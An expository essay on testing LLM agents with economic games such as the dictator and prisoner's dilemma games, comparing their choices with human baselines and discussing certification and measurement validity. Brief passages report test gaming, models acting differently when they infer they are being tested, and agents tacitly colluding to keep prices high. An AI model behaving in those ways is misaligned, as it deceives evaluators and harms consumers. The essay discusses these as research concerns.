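# Testing AI agents with behavioural experiments, and what the results say about human decision-making

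## What a behavioural experiment on an AI agent is

A behavioural experiment puts a decision-maker in a fixed situation, with known options and payoffs, and records the choice. Economists and psychologists designed such experiments for people. Researchers have recently also run them on large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Some want to know how these systems behave when given a choice. Others hope that a model's answers can substitute for those of human participants, who are slower and cost more.

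In the dictator game, one player, the dictator, receives some money and decides how much of it to give to a stranger, who has no say. *Measuring Behavior Portability in Large Language Models* (Dong, Kunievsky and Evans, 2026) runs this game with language models in short trials. In each trial, a program draws an endowment at random between 250 and 2,000 dollars. It then sends the model a header announcing a standard allocation experiment, followed by the task. If the endowment is 1,000 dollars, the task says that the model has 1,000 dollars, may pass any part of it to an anonymous participant, and should answer with one whole number from 0 to 1,000. Neither the participant nor the money is real. A second language model, GPT-4.1-mini, extracts the number from the reply, and the researchers discard any reply without a clear number. If the model gave an ordinary reply such as "500", the data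 would show an endowment of 1,000 and a gift of 500.

The protocol consists of the instructions, the options, the payoffs, their order and the rule for recording the answer. The experiment tests an LLM agent, which is a large language model set up to make choices or take actions, together with its instructions, its tools and the code around it. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) calls that code the harness. In the dictator game, the harness is a simple loop that fills in the endowment, sends the text and records the number. The textbook also defines "agent" more strictly, as a system that observes the effects of its actions and adapts. A one-shot game gives the agent no effects to observe, so it tests how the agent chooses but not how it learns from consequences.

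### How a language model arrives at an answer

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It uses the text so far to compute a probability for every token that could come next. The software picks one, adds it to the text, and the model repeats the calculation. In the trial above, the software picked "500", but "400" and "0" also had some probability.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models*, calculate the gift from the model's next-token probabilities instead of picking one token. They take the ten most probable next tokens, keep those that are valid gifts, rescale their probabilities to add up to one, and use them to compute the average gift. In an invented example with an endowment of 100, if "50" has probability 0.6, "40" has 0.2, "0" has 0.1 and the rest are not numbers, the recorded gift is (0.6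 × 50 + 0.2 × 40 + 0.1 × 0) / 0.9, or about 42.

Most studies do let the software pick, and then a setting called temperature matters. If the model gives token i a raw score z_i, the probability of picking it at temperature T is

p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

At temperature 1, the software samples from the model's own probabilities unchanged. If "500" is twice as probable as "400" at that setting, it becomes four times as probable at temperature 0.5 and only about 1.4 times as probable at temperature 2. At temperature 0, the software always picks the most probable token. Dong and colleagues sample at temperature 1, so sending the same prompt many times can produce different answers. A hundred of these answers are all draws from one model's distribution, so their spread is not equivalent to the spread among a hundred human participants, who are different decision-makers, each observed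 once.

The training that produces these probabilities also affects how a model's choices can be interpreted. Developers first train the model to predict the next token across an enormous body of text. The resulting model continues text but does not reliably follow instructions. Instruction tuning trains it further on prompts paired with good responses that people have written. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, which usually follows, people rate the model's replies, a separate model learns to predict the ratings, and the developers adjust the first model so that its replies get high predicted ratings. A model that splits the money evenly might therefore be reproducing what people have written about sharing, or what raters liked. In *Benevolent Dictators?*, Einwiller, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues (2025) found that most of the eight models they tested tended towards a 50/50 split.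 They offer several explanations, including training bias, an absence of self-interest, and fairness as the safe answer, but acknowledge that these are hard to isolate.

Prompts often ask for chain-of-thought reasoning, in which the model writes out intermediate steps before it answers. Dong and colleagues end half of their prompts by asking for only the answer, and the other half by asking the model to reason step by step and put the answer on the last line. The steps can change the answer because the model predicts the final number from text that includes them. Some models, such as DeepSeek-R1, write out steps without being asked because their developers trained them to. The steps may not accurately describe how the model arrived at the number.

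The other is the persona, a description of a person, sometimes only one word long, that the prompt tells the model to adopt. Zhang and colleagues gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model, the same dictator game with different openings. With no persona, it gave away 46.4 percent of the money on average. As "a generous decision maker" it gave 49.1 percent, and as "a selfish decision maker" 22.1 percent. The generous persona had little effect because the model was already near an even split, and the selfish one still left giving well above zero. A persona changes how likely the model is to make each choice, but the size of the change has to be found by experiment. *Can Machines Think Like Humans?* (Ma, 2024) found that a human-like identity alone did not produce human-like giving.

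### The standard games

Four games recur in this literature. Economists have a benchmark for each, which is what a player would choose if they cared only about their own money and expected the other players to care only about theirs. People's choices differ from the benchmark in all four games.

In the dictator game, the dictator divides a sum between themselves and a recipient, who can neither refuse nor retaliate. A selfish dictator gives nothing, but people give about 28 percent on average, according to a 2011 meta-study by Christoph Engel that Einwiller and colleagues use as their human baseline. It is less clear why people give. *Do people expect different behavior from large language models* (2026) describes the game as a pure measure of prosociality, but explains the giving by the psychological discomfort of breaking a norm of equal division. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) lists altruism,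 fairness norms and concern for one's self-image as possible explanations. The game alone does not show which of these motives leads people to give.

In the ultimatum game, a proposer offers part of a sum to a responder. If the responder accepts, they divide the sum as proposed, and if the responder refuses, both get nothing. A selfish responder would accept any positive amount, so a selfish proposer would offer the smallest one possible. In practice, people usually offer 40 to 50 percent, and responders often refuse low offers. A high offer may come from generosity or from fear of a refusal. To distinguish these motives, researchers often also run the dictator game, in which the responder cannot refuse.

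In the trust game, a first mover sends a partner any amount of an endowment, or nothing, and the experimenter multiplies what is sent, often by three. The partner then chooses how much to return, if anything. A selfish partner returns nothing, and a selfish first mover who expects this sends nothing. People typically send about half, and on average they get back roughly what they sent.

In the public goods game, each member of a group decides how much of an endowment to put into a common pool. The experimenter multiplies the pool and divides it equally among all members, regardless of what each put in. Dong and colleagues use groups of four and multipliers between 1.1 and 2.5. With a multiplier of 2, a dollar put into the pool becomes two dollars, and the contributor gets back 50 cents. Contributing benefits the group but loses the contributor money, so a selfish player contributes nothing.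 People commonly start by contributing around half of their endowment and give less as the rounds go on.

### Two uses and where they came from

One use of these experiments is to evaluate how a particular agent, with particular instructions, behaves when money, risk or another party is involved. The research programme behind this use began a few years before OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022. In *Machine behaviour*, Rahwan, Cebrian and colleagues (2019) argued that the study of intelligent machines needed a research agenda wider than computer science, with insights from across the sciences. Just before that, Iyad Rahwan had written in a blog post, quoted in SF Magazine's *Understanding Machine Behavior*, that machines should count as "a new class of actors with their own behavioral patterns and ecology".

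Language models soon became the obvious actors to study. *Evidence of behavior consistent with self-interest and altruism* (2023) put several OpenAI models through dictator games. The experimenters first checked whether each model would take the largest payoff when nobody else was involved, using tokens that buy the company's services as a real incentive. Many later studies omit this check, but giving money away is no evidence of altruism in a system that shows no preference for more money over less. Only the most advanced model took the largest payoff more often than not, in 92 percent of trials. That model was also the most generous in the dictator games, and shared at rates similar to people's. In the same year, Marcel Binz and Eric Schulz's *Using Cognitive Psychology to Understand GPT-3* took the approach beyond economics by giving OpenAI's GPT-3 tasks on decision-making, information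 search, deliberation and causal reasoning.

The other use is to let the model stand in for people. Horton, Filippas and Manning (2023) argued for this in *Large Language Models as Simulated Economic Agents*, calling the model *Homo silicus*. Economists have long worked with *Homo economicus*, an imaginary rational person. They give this person resources, information and preferences, then deduce how the person would behave. Horton and his colleagues argue that a language model can fill the same role by simulation, because its training text is full of people bargaining, shopping and complaining about prices. Their stated aim is to find a cheap way to explore ideas about people, not to study the model's own behaviour, and they hold that any result still needs confirmation from human data.

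The method of these early studies from 2023 is still in use, but their percentages are out of date because newer models have long since replaced the ones they tested. Horton and colleagues ran the experiments in their first draft on versions of GPT-3. In their February 2026 revision, they call those results "woefully out-of-date" and move them to an appendix. *BehaviorBench* (Huang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) compares 20 models, including Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

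The two uses call for different measures, even in the same game. In the beauty contest, everyone picks a number from 0 to 100, and the winner is whoever comes closest to two-thirds of the average. A good proxy picks numbers in the same proportions as people do, while a good player predicts people's average and picks two-thirds of it. A perfect proxy would not win very often, because it would win about as often as the people it copies. Huang and colleagues therefore assess simulation by the distance between the model's distribution of choices and the human one, and strategic play by how often the model beats recorded human players.

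How to interpret the 46.4 percent that Zhang and colleagues recorded also depends on the purpose of the experiment. It tells someone evaluating the agent that this model gives away nearly half under this prompt, but for someone who wants a proxy for people, it is an error of about 18 percentage points against the human average.

### Three claims

Researchers draw conclusions of quite different strength from such numbers, and often slide from one to the next without notice.

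The most modest claim is that the experiment measures something about how the agent behaves. For this to be true, the result has to recur when someone repeats the trial, and it has to stay the same under changes that don't affect the decision. If an agent gives half of a sum to "Player A" but a tenth of the same sum to "Employee 47", the result reflects the label as much as the agent. This claim needs no human data, because an agent could behave reliably without behaving like any human.

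A claim that an agent's choices predict what people will choose does need human data. Agreement between the agent's choices and people's is called a behavioural match, and it has several levels. A model may match only the direction of an effect, or also the average choice, the whole distribution of choices, or particular people's choices trial by trial. A match at one level does not guarantee a match at the next. For example, a model that gave away exactly 28 percent every time in the dictator game would match the human average but resemble hardly any individual player.

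The strongest claim is that the agent shares a process with people, meaning that it arrives at its choices by the same steps. This claim is at issue in the dispute over Centaur, a language model trained on human choices from psychology experiments. Predicting human choices well does not establish it. Horton and colleagues took three personas, one that cares only about its own payoff, one only about fairness and one only about the total payoff, and mixed them in the proportions that best reproduced human choices in six simple dictator games. On new two-stage games, the mixtures predicted human choices with a mean squared error of 0.094, about half the 0.182 of the same models without personas. They call the inference that people are such a mixture "too strong", because nobody yet knows why a given prompt improves the fit or how the model's internal workings relate to human behaviour.

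A single choice may not reveal the motive behind it. In one of the games, the dictator chooses between 400 for each player and a split that gives the other player 750 and the dictator 375. In the original experiment, 52 percent of the human subjects chose the equal split. A dictator who cares only about fairness would choose it because it is equal, and one who cares only about their own payoff would choose it because 400 is more than 375. The recorded choice can't distinguish these motives in either people or models. A second game separates them by offering either 200 for the other player and 700 for the dictator, or 600 each. The selfish dictator takes the 700 and the fair one takes the 600. In this game, 73 percent of people chose 600 each, which is evidence that most of them were not purely selfish. They may have wanted equality or just the larger total, since 1,200 is more than 900.

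## Why test AI agents with experiments built for people

Developers usually test language models with benchmarks, which are sets of questions with known answers. MMLU, one of the best known, has 57 tasks in subjects from mathematics to the humanities, and a model's score is the share of questions it gets right. The dictator game can't be scored this way, because no gift between 0 and 1,000 dollars is correct. Ma argues that many complex tasks have this problem, and that benchmark scores become worthless because the questions tend to end up in the training data of later models.

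Chen, Hansen and Lu object in *AI Governance Grounded in Experimental Economics* that most benchmarks test a single response from one model to one user, while an agent that sets prices or negotiates contracts deals with others who react to it. A model that is harmless as a chatbot could still keep prices high together with a competitor's model. Economists already have games for studying such situations.

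### Opaque decision-makers

We can predict how some machines will behave from their design. Jackson, Mei and colleagues (2025), in *AI Behavioral Science*, give the example of a robotic vacuum cleaner, which follows an algorithm that anyone with access can inspect. But a language-model agent can take an open-ended range of actions, and its developer often keeps the training data and procedures secret. Even an engineer who knew everything about a model's architecture and training data might be unable to predict its responses, according to van Duijn and colleagues. Jackson and his colleagues therefore want to study such agents the way behavioural scientists study people, whose brains are also poorly understood.

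Ma calls both people and models "epistemically opaque", meaning an observer does not know all the relevant steps between input and decision. He says computer scientists tend to respond by aiming for prediction, accepting a formula they cannot interpret if its forecasts are accurate, while social scientists tend to aim for explanation and look for the conditions that cause a choice. If an agent gives away half of its money, for example, a statistical model fitted to its past gifts might forecast the next one very well. An experimenter would change only the description of the recipient, then only the amount the agent starts with, to see which changes the gift. Ma thinks prediction alone is not enough for agents in social settings, because a forecast fitted to one set of data may fail in a new context. He also hopes experiments will reveal a model's internal mechanisms, which is a much stronger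 claim, since the experimenter still sees only inputs and choices.

Researchers used this method on AI systems well before ChatGPT. *Closing the AI Knowledge Gap* (Epstein, Payne and colleagues, 2018) cites a 2013 study by Latanya Sweeney, who varied the names typed into Google's search engine and found, without needing Google's code, that racially associated names brought up a disproportionate number of results about arrests. Epstein and his colleagues wanted more such work because engineers were building systems faster than anyone was studying them. They searched 7,241 papers from a leading machine-learning conference for phrases such as "we propose" and "we examine", and found that papers with new models had far outpaced papers that only studied existing ones.

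Behavioural experiments suit language models better than people in one respect. An experimenter can change one sentence of the instructions, keep everything else fixed, and repeat the trial thousands of times without earlier trials affecting later ones.

### Human baselines and comparable parameters

Decades of experiments on people also provide results to compare an agent's with. In the lecture slides *AI Behavioral Science*, which share their title with the paper, Mei, Xie and colleagues use games played by 68,779 people from 58 countries. In what they call a Turing test, they draw one choice by the model and one by a person, and the model wins if its choice is the more common of the two among people. They repeat this 10,000 times. The measure rewards typical choices, so a model that always made the most common human choice would never lose, although no real population behaves like that.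 This may partly explain why some models came out as "more human than human".

Economists can also summarise many choices in a few numbers by looking for the objective that an agent acts as if it were maximising. Jackson and his colleagues want a short description of the agent's choices that they can also use to predict its choices in other games. They don't claim that the agent actually calculates this objective.

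Lu, Dhanda and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences*, take their formula from a study of human players by Boris van Leeuwen and Ingela Alger. Its core, for a single outcome, is

u = own payoff − α × max(0, other's payoff − own payoff) − β × max(0, own payoff − other's payoff)

Here α measures envy, the dislike of getting less than the other player, and β measures guilt, the dislike of getting more. The full formula has a third parameter, κ, for what Lu and colleagues call Kantian morality. κ is the weight on the payoff the agent would get if the other player followed the same strategy.

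In the sequential prisoner's dilemma, two players move one after the other, and each either cooperates or defects. If both cooperate, each gets 65 points. If the first cooperates and the second defects, the second gets 90 and the first gets 10. The human estimate of β is 0.24, so once the first player has cooperated, defecting is worth 90 − 0.24 × 80 = 70.8 to the second, which is more than 65. For OpenAI's GPT-4o, β is 0.61, so defecting is worth only 41.2 and cooperating is better. These calculations ignore κ, which is small for both. In the experiment, 31 percent of people cooperated at this point, and GPT-4o cooperated in 98 percent of trials.

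### The certification proposal

Chen and colleagues want to build regulation on such estimates. An evaluator would first choose games that resemble the agent's future job, such as repeated pricing games for an agent that sets prices, or trust games for one that manages other people's money. The evaluator would then estimate the model's parameters from its play and compare them with people's. The same formula gives the best choice for any set of payoffs, so a developer who wants the model to have different preferences can use it to generate hundreds of solutions as training data and fine-tune the model (train it further) on them.

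The evaluator would then test the agent in situations outside its training and certify it for one kind of use, with a particular model version, instructions, tools and powers. Changing any of these would require a new test. The developer would not have to publish any code. In the lighter version of the scheme, if the model later caused harm, courts would presume that a developer who had passed the tests and made the required disclosures was not negligent, unless the other side showed otherwise. In the stronger version, high-impact systems would need insurance, and insurers would have their own reasons to ask for a certificate.

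A company could train its model to recognise the famous games and play them nicely. Chen and colleagues respond that evaluators can vary the payoffs and the story in too many ways for anyone to prepare for all of them, and that an agent that plays "fair" whatever the payoffs are is easy to spot. They would treat deliberate test detection like the defeat devices that carmakers have used to cheat on emissions tests.

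Lu and colleagues showed that an experiment built for people can be run on an AI model. They ran 50 sessions with an August 2024 version of GPT-4o, which is now old. In each session, the model played a sequential prisoner's dilemma, a simplified trust game and a simplified ultimatum game, each with six sets of payoffs, for a total of 18 scenarios. It chose for both roles and stated what it expected the other player to do. The human data came from van Leeuwen and Alger's 112 subjects.

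In the prisoner's dilemma, GPT-4o cooperated far more than people did, and its choices hardly changed with the payoffs. Between 18 and 43 percent of people cooperated as first movers, depending on the payoffs, compared with 94 to 100 percent for GPT-4o. GPT-4o predicted that only about half of first movers would cooperate, which did not match its own play. Even when told to be purely self-interested, it answered cooperation with cooperation practically every time.

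Lu and colleagues then fine-tuned two copies of the model, each on 400 prisoner's dilemmas with worked solutions. One copy learned from the choices of a purely selfish player, and the other from a player with κ = 0.5. In one example, a selfish first mover expects 28 percent of partners to return cooperation and 11 percent to cooperate even after a defection. Cooperating yields 0.28 × 81 + 0.72 × 34 = 47.16 points on average, and defecting yields 0.11 × 90 + 0.89 × 38 = 43.72, so even a selfish player should cooperate.

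| | People | GPT-4o | Selfish copy | Kantian copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperates as first mover | 30% | 97% | 100% | 98% |
| Cooperates after cooperation | 31% | 98% | 0% | 89% |
| Returns money in the trust game | 33% | 95% | 55% | 88% |
| Envy (α) | 0.16 | 0.04 | −0.03 | −0.01 |
| Guilt (β) | 0.24 | 0.61 | 0.22 | 0.44 |
| Kantian weight (κ) | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.17 | 0.41 |

The training clearly changed the model's behaviour but only partly installed the intended preferences. All three parameters should be zero for the selfish copy, and the Kantian copy should have no guilt. The selfish copy also opened by cooperating in every prisoner's dilemma, even when its own stated expectations made this a bad choice. Lu and colleagues suspect that their training set had too many cases where opening with cooperation was the better choice. If so, the model may have learned "cooperate first, then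 defect" rather than the calculation behind it.

Some effects went beyond the games. Chen and colleagues report that the Kantian copy's score for resisting jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training) rose from 0.22 to 0.84, but its rate of made-up facts did not improve. Lu and colleagues let pairs of agents set prices in a simulated market, where the competitive price was 1.47 and the monopoly price 1.93. With instructions that stressed long-run profit, GPT-4o ended up at 1.84 on average, the selfish copy at 1.73 and the Kantian copy at 1.64. The pricing experiment was small, with three runs per condition.

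The estimates have also changed too much for a regulator to base a certificate on them yet. Chen and colleagues put GPT-4o's guilt at 0.67 and its envy at 0.18, probably from an earlier version of the study, but in the February 2026 version the figures are 0.61 and 0.04. The finding about guilt still holds, but envy falls from roughly the human level to less than a quarter of it. Chen and colleagues also write that other frontier models behave similarly, but in the 2026 version two small reasoning models from OpenAI, o3-mini and o4-mini, almost never cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma.

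### Does the test measure the same thing?

Calling β "guilt" assumes that the games measure the same thing in a model as in people. Psychologists say a test has construct validity if it measures the trait it is named after. Van Duijn and colleagues point out that experiments designed for humans assume a subject with a body, beliefs, desires and a self that continues through time, and that language models have none of these in any obvious sense.

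To compare two groups, a test also needs measurement invariance, meaning that its items relate to the trait in the same way in both groups. *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models* (2023) notes that psychologists check for this even when they move a test from one group of people to another. Suppose a questionnaire measures extraversion with two items, "I am talkative" and "I tend to be quiet", on a scale from 1 to 5. People who agree with one usually disagree with the other, so the scorer reverses the second answer and takes the average. If a model answers 4 to both, the reversed answer is 2 and the average is 3. The model looks moderately extraverted, even though it just agreed with both statements.

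In 2023, Dorner and colleagues gave a standard personality questionnaire to three language models, according to *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026). The models tended to agree with opposite items, an effect of up to 1.5 points on the scale. Their answers also did not group into the five traits that the questionnaire finds in people, even where the usual check of internal consistency looked fine. In *Cognitive phantoms in LLMs through the lens of latent variables*, Peereboom, Schwabe and Kleinberg (2024) compared people with three models on two other questionnaires and concluded that the human traits may not exist in the models at all. *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses* (2026) gave 50 models 45 questionnaires. A single dimension accounted for 47.1 percent of the variation between models, which suggests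 that the many trait names exaggerate how many ways the models differ.

*Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead* (2025) argues that researchers cannot interpret a model's score as they would a person's without evidence of invariance.

I think this is right about scores named after human traits. It is less clear how much it counts against economic games, since nearly all of this evidence comes from questionnaires, in which a model describes itself. But games have a similar problem. A person who shares money may be weighing fairness against gain, whereas GPT-4o shared and cooperated at nearly the same rate whatever the payoffs were. Lu and colleagues suspect it followed a fixed rule such as "cooperate when possible". A guilt parameter of 0.61 can summarise such a rule without measuring any aversion to inequality. Lu and colleagues also say that their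 parameters are descriptive and do not recover the model's true preferences.

### Unpaid players and unfamiliar failures

Economists pay participants according to their choices, so that being generous costs them money. GPT-4o earned nothing in what Chen and colleagues call "incentivized games". It was only told in the prompt that each point was worth 50 cents. When Lu and colleagues raised this to 50 and then 5,000 dollars, the results stayed about the same. Chen and colleagues count this as robustness, but the same result would be expected if the money gave the model no incentive.

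Researchers can reply that they do not need to pay the model, because they are asking only which action it chooses under stated payoffs, and whether that choice stays the same when the wording changes but the payoffs do not. An agent that sets prices for a company does not keep the profits either, so the unpaid test arguably resembles the job. This seems a good defence of using the test to measure how an agent acts, but it does not justify calling the agent generous.

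Another objection is that experiments built around human weaknesses may miss the weaknesses of machines. In *Synthetic AI Agents for Experimental Social Science*, Henning and Camerer (2026) describe a simulated market in which human traders often drive an asset's price to about three times its real value before it crashes. Agents built on six language models mostly traded close to the real value. The agents look better than people here, but the experiment was designed to detect a mistake that people make.

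Jackson and his colleagues list problems that have less of a parallel in people. Training a model on one narrow task can make it behave badly on unrelated ones. Large groups of agents have coordinated in ways that nobody anticipated. A model may have been trained on descriptions of the classic experiments, and may behave differently when it infers that someone is testing it. Jackson and his colleagues still defend behavioural testing if researchers report how much the results vary with the wording of the prompt, repeat their tests as models change, and look for different modes of behaviour within a single model. Evaluators can run these tests alongside ones designed specifically for AI.

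Henning and Camerer are more impatient with the critics. They call a published checklist of AI flaws a "to-do list" for researchers and point to how quickly past flaws have disappeared. Their argument is mainly about models as substitutes for human subjects, which developers can train to match human data. It does little to address measurement invariance, because a better model can still give answers that mean something different from a person's. Rapid changes in a model also make last year's measurements less useful.

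### Predicting what the agent does next

The most defensible reply is to drop the claim about shared traits. Chen and colleagues accept that any set of choices can be summarised with a few parameters, and that a behavioural profile is useful only if it predicts behaviour beyond the games that produced it. On this view, β is useful if it helps an evaluator predict how the agent will later set prices or handle a client's money, even if it does not measure guilt. Certification therefore falls on the prediction side of Ma's contrast, despite its origins in social science.

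Whether a profile predicts anything has to be tested, and the answer may differ from one setting to another. Lu and colleagues' proof of concept does not settle the question, because it showed that agents trained differently set different prices but did not use the estimated parameters to forecast those prices. In hindsight, GPT-4o's result can be explained in more than one way. It had the highest guilt estimate of the three agents, and it also charged customers the most under the profit-focused instructions. High prices seem odd for an agent that supposedly dislikes getting more than others, but quite natural for one that cooperates with whoever it is playing against, which in this market was its competitor. An evaluator forecasting the prices in advance would have had to choose between these two interpretations.

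## What matching behaviour can show about the process behind it

GPT-4o's choices fit more than one explanation, a problem psychologists and economists faced with people long before language models existed. They could observe what someone chose, but had to infer how the person arrived at the choice. They also disagreed about whether a good theory needs to describe that process correctly.

### Problem, procedure and hardware

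In 1982, the neuroscientist David Marr proposed three levels for studying any system that processes information. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (Ku, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) applies them to AI. At the computational level, researchers ask what problem the system solves and what the ideal solution would be. At the algorithmic level, they ask which representations and steps the system uses to reach or approximate that solution. At the implementation level, they ask how physical parts carry out those steps.

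One of Marr's examples was a cash register. Shoppers expect the same total whatever order the cashier rings up the items in. Addition has this property, so it describes the problem the register solves, but not how the register solves it. An old register turns gears and a new one runs a program, and a customer who sees only the totals can't tell which kind produced them.

The claim that a language model decides as people do is about the algorithmic level, while choices are evidence mainly about the computational level. Several linguists raised this objection to using language models to study human language. *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!* (2026), a reply to them, accepts that models and people differ in important ways, but says researchers have found interesting parallels between the structures linguists posit and the representations inside neural networks. If so, the case for a similarity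 rests on evidence from inside the models as well as on their behaviour.

### Same answers, different steps

The cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn called two systems weakly equivalent if they produce the same outputs from the same inputs, and strongly equivalent if they also use the same procedure, built from the same basic operations. The textbook chapter *Using Functional Analysis to Explain Cognition* illustrates the difference with ELIZA, a 1960s program that imitated a psychotherapist. Some people who typed to ELIZA were hard to convince that it was not human. But the program worked by matching incoming sentences to templates and turning them into replies, and its programmer, Joseph Weizenbaum, had not tried to model understanding.

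Buller, in *Confirmation and the Computational Paradigm*, discusses a numerical case. A computer receives the numbers 1 to 6 and outputs 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and 126. The first five outputs suggest that it simply returns its input, but the sixth rules this out. All six fit the formula

(n − 1)(n − 2)(n − 3)(n − 4)(n − 5) + n

which predicts 727 for an input of 7. Suppose the computer does output 727. Its program might still end with "+ (2n − n)" instead of "+ n". The steps would then be different, but the outputs would be the same for every possible input.

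Further behavioural tests can eliminate some rival explanations, but never those that predict the same behaviour in every case. Buller points out that if a machine can compute something, there are indefinitely many ways to compute it. To find out which one a system uses, researchers need evidence about what happens between input and output.

Response times can help distinguish between processes that produce the same answers. In a classic experiment, Saul Sternberg showed people a list of up to six digits, then asked whether a particular digit had been on it. People could answer correctly by going through the remembered list and stopping when they found the digit, or by going through the whole list every time, but the two methods take different amounts of time. If people stopped when they found the digit, they would on average check about half of the list before a "yes" and all of it before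 a "no", so each extra digit would slow "yes" answers only half as much as "no" answers. Sternberg found that each extra digit slowed both equally, which suggests that people check the whole list.

Buller uses this result to argue against assuming that people use the simplest procedure that fits their behaviour. Stopping early would be more efficient, but people apparently don't do it. The assumption is at least as risky with language models, whose procedures come from training and may not be simple.

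### Shoppers who choose at random

Two very different processes can lead consumers to buy less of a product when its price rises. Economists usually derive this pattern by assuming that consumers choose what they like best. In 1962, Gary Becker showed that it would also appear, on average, if consumers picked at random from everything they could afford, a process that involves hardly any deciding.

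Peck (2006), in *A Quick Look at Becker's Irrational Consumer*, proves it in a few lines. A shopper has an income I and spends a share s of it on onions, at price p, and the rest on other things. The number of onions is

x = sI / p

Now let s be random, with an average of s̄. The average purchase is s̄I / p, which falls as p rises. With 60 dollars to spend and an average share of one half, the random shopper buys an average of 15 onions at 2 dollars each, or 10 at 3 dollars each.

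A careful shopper, by contrast, maximises the utility function x^(1/2) × y^(1/2), where x is the amount of onions and y is the amount of other things. This shopper always spends half of the income on onions, and so buys 15 at the lower price and 10 at the higher one. Both shoppers have the same average demand at every price. *Of Microfoundations (In Memoriam Gary Becker)* (2018) explains that the fixed budget produces this pattern, however the shopper decides.

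Single purchases do distinguish the random shopper from the careful one. The random shopper might buy 5 onions one week and 25 the next at the same price, while the careful one buys 15 every time. Peck also notes that the random shopper's average purchases satisfy the weak axiom of revealed preference, a standard test of whether choices are consistent, although single random choices can violate it. Similarly, if a researcher runs a language model a hundred times and averages the answers, the averages may look like the choices of an agent with stable preferences even if the individual answers do not.

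### A worked example: fairness or a copied habit

Looking at the whole distribution of choices solves Becker's problem but not the general one. Take the formula for envy (α) and guilt (β) that Lu and colleagues used, without their moral parameter κ. This is the Fehr-Schmidt model, named after the economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt. Suppose that a group of people decide exactly as it describes, and that each of them, as dictator, has 100 tokens and gives away g. The dictator keeps 100 − g and the recipient gets g. As long as the dictator is ahead, which means for gifts up to 50, the dictator's utility is

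u = (100 − g) − β(100 − 2g) = 100(1 − β) + (2β − 1)g

Each extra token given changes this by 2β − 1. If β is above 0.5, the change is positive, and the dictator keeps giving until the amounts are equal. If β is below 0.5, the dictator gives nothing. Nobody gives more than 50, because the dictator would then lose tokens and also fall behind:

u = (100 − g) − α(2g − 100)

Suppose 60 percent of the group have a β above 0.5. They give 50, the others give 0, and the mean gift is 30.

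Now imagine a machine that does no weighing. In the text it learned from, 60 percent of the answers to this question were "half" and the rest were "nothing", and it gives those answers at the same rates. Its gifts have the same mean as the group's, 30, and the same distribution, so more trials of this game, however many, will not reveal a difference in the overall distribution.

A change to the game will. Let the experimenter triple every token given, so that the recipient gets 3g. For a dictator who is ahead,

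u = (100 − g) − β(100 − 4g) = 100(1 − β) + (4β − 1)g

A gift of 25 now leaves both players with 75 tokens, and it is the best choice for anyone with a β above 0.25. That includes all the earlier givers and also people with a β between 0.25 and 0.5, who gave nothing before. The model therefore predicts at least as many givers as before, each giving 25 instead of 50, and a mean gift between 15 and 25. The machine still gives 50 in 60 percent of trials, which leaves it with 50 tokens and the recipient with 150. If α is zero or more, that is not the best choice for any β.

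Tripling the gift would not identify every machine that matches people's choices through a different process. A machine that applies the rule "make the final amounts equal" in 60 percent of trials would give 25, just as the people do. To distinguish this machine from people, the experimenter can give the recipient only one token for every three the dictator gives. Equality then takes a gift of 75, and a Fehr-Schmidt dictator gives that much only if β is above 0.75. People with a β of 0.6 would therefore give nothing, while the machine would give 75 in 60 percent of trials.

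Repeating the trial also helps distinguish the two processes. Someone with a fixed β makes the same choice every time, but the copying machine draws at random each time, so its chance of giving the same amount five times in a row is 0.6⁵ + 0.4⁵, or about 9 percent.

Real people's gifts vary more than this model allows, since it permits only two gifts in each version of the game, except from people exactly at the threshold. But researchers can use the same procedure in real experiments by finding a condition in which the rival explanations predict different choices, and running it. Shah, Warstadt and colleagues (2026) call such conditions diagnostic contrasts in *On the use of foundation models in cognitive science*, and want researchers to build their comparisons around them. They warn that a model can fit human data well overall and still fail on the contrast that the original experiment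 was about.

### When the choices differ

Many processes could explain why two decision-makers make the same choices, but a mismatch can rule one out. If both use the same process with the same settings on the same input, they will choose alike, apart from chance. When they reliably choose differently, at least one of the process, the settings and the input must differ.

Two people can decide in the same way and still give different amounts. In the plain dictator game, a person with a β (aversion to having more than the other player) of 0.3 gives nothing, while a person with a β of 0.6 gives 50. A difference in average generosity between a model and people is therefore weak evidence that their processes differ. The evidence is much stronger if the model responds to a change in payoffs in a way that no setting of the human process would produce, such as still giving 50 when gifts are tripled.

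Humans and models may also receive different input in what is nominally the same experiment. van Duijn and colleagues note that human participants often get instructions, practice trials and attention checks, while models get a single prompt. A model that gives 50 in the tripled game might have missed the word "triple". To check this, an experimenter can ask the model how much each player would have after a gift of 50. If it answers 50 for the giver and 150 for the recipient, and still gives 50 when the prompt is reworded several ways, it probably didn't miss the word.

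Cognitive scientists discuss such cases using the linguist Noam Chomsky's distinction between competence and performance. *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (2024) defines performance as how closely a system's behaviour meets the standard for success on a task, and competence as its capacity to meet that standard under ideal conditions. Good performance can occur without competence, as when a student cheats, and competence can occur without good performance, as when an anxious student knows the material but fails. Psychologists keep both possibilities in mind when they study people, but researchers studying language models almost always consider only the first. They doubt that a model's success shows competence, but treat its failure as proof that it lacks competence.

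Models can fail a test for reasons that have little to do with the ability being tested. *Deflating Deflationism* (2025) gives the example of models failing to count the letters in "strawberry". A model may receive the word as three tokens, "str", "aw" and "berry", and so never get the separate letters. The format of the question can also cause failures. *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models* (2023) compares models' answers to questions about a sentence with the probabilities they assign to the sentence itself. A model can answer wrongly even though its probabilities contain the right information. *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models* (2024) predicts that extra demands like having to answer a question hurt weaker models more than stronger ones, much as young children fail a complicated version of a task but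 can do a simple one.

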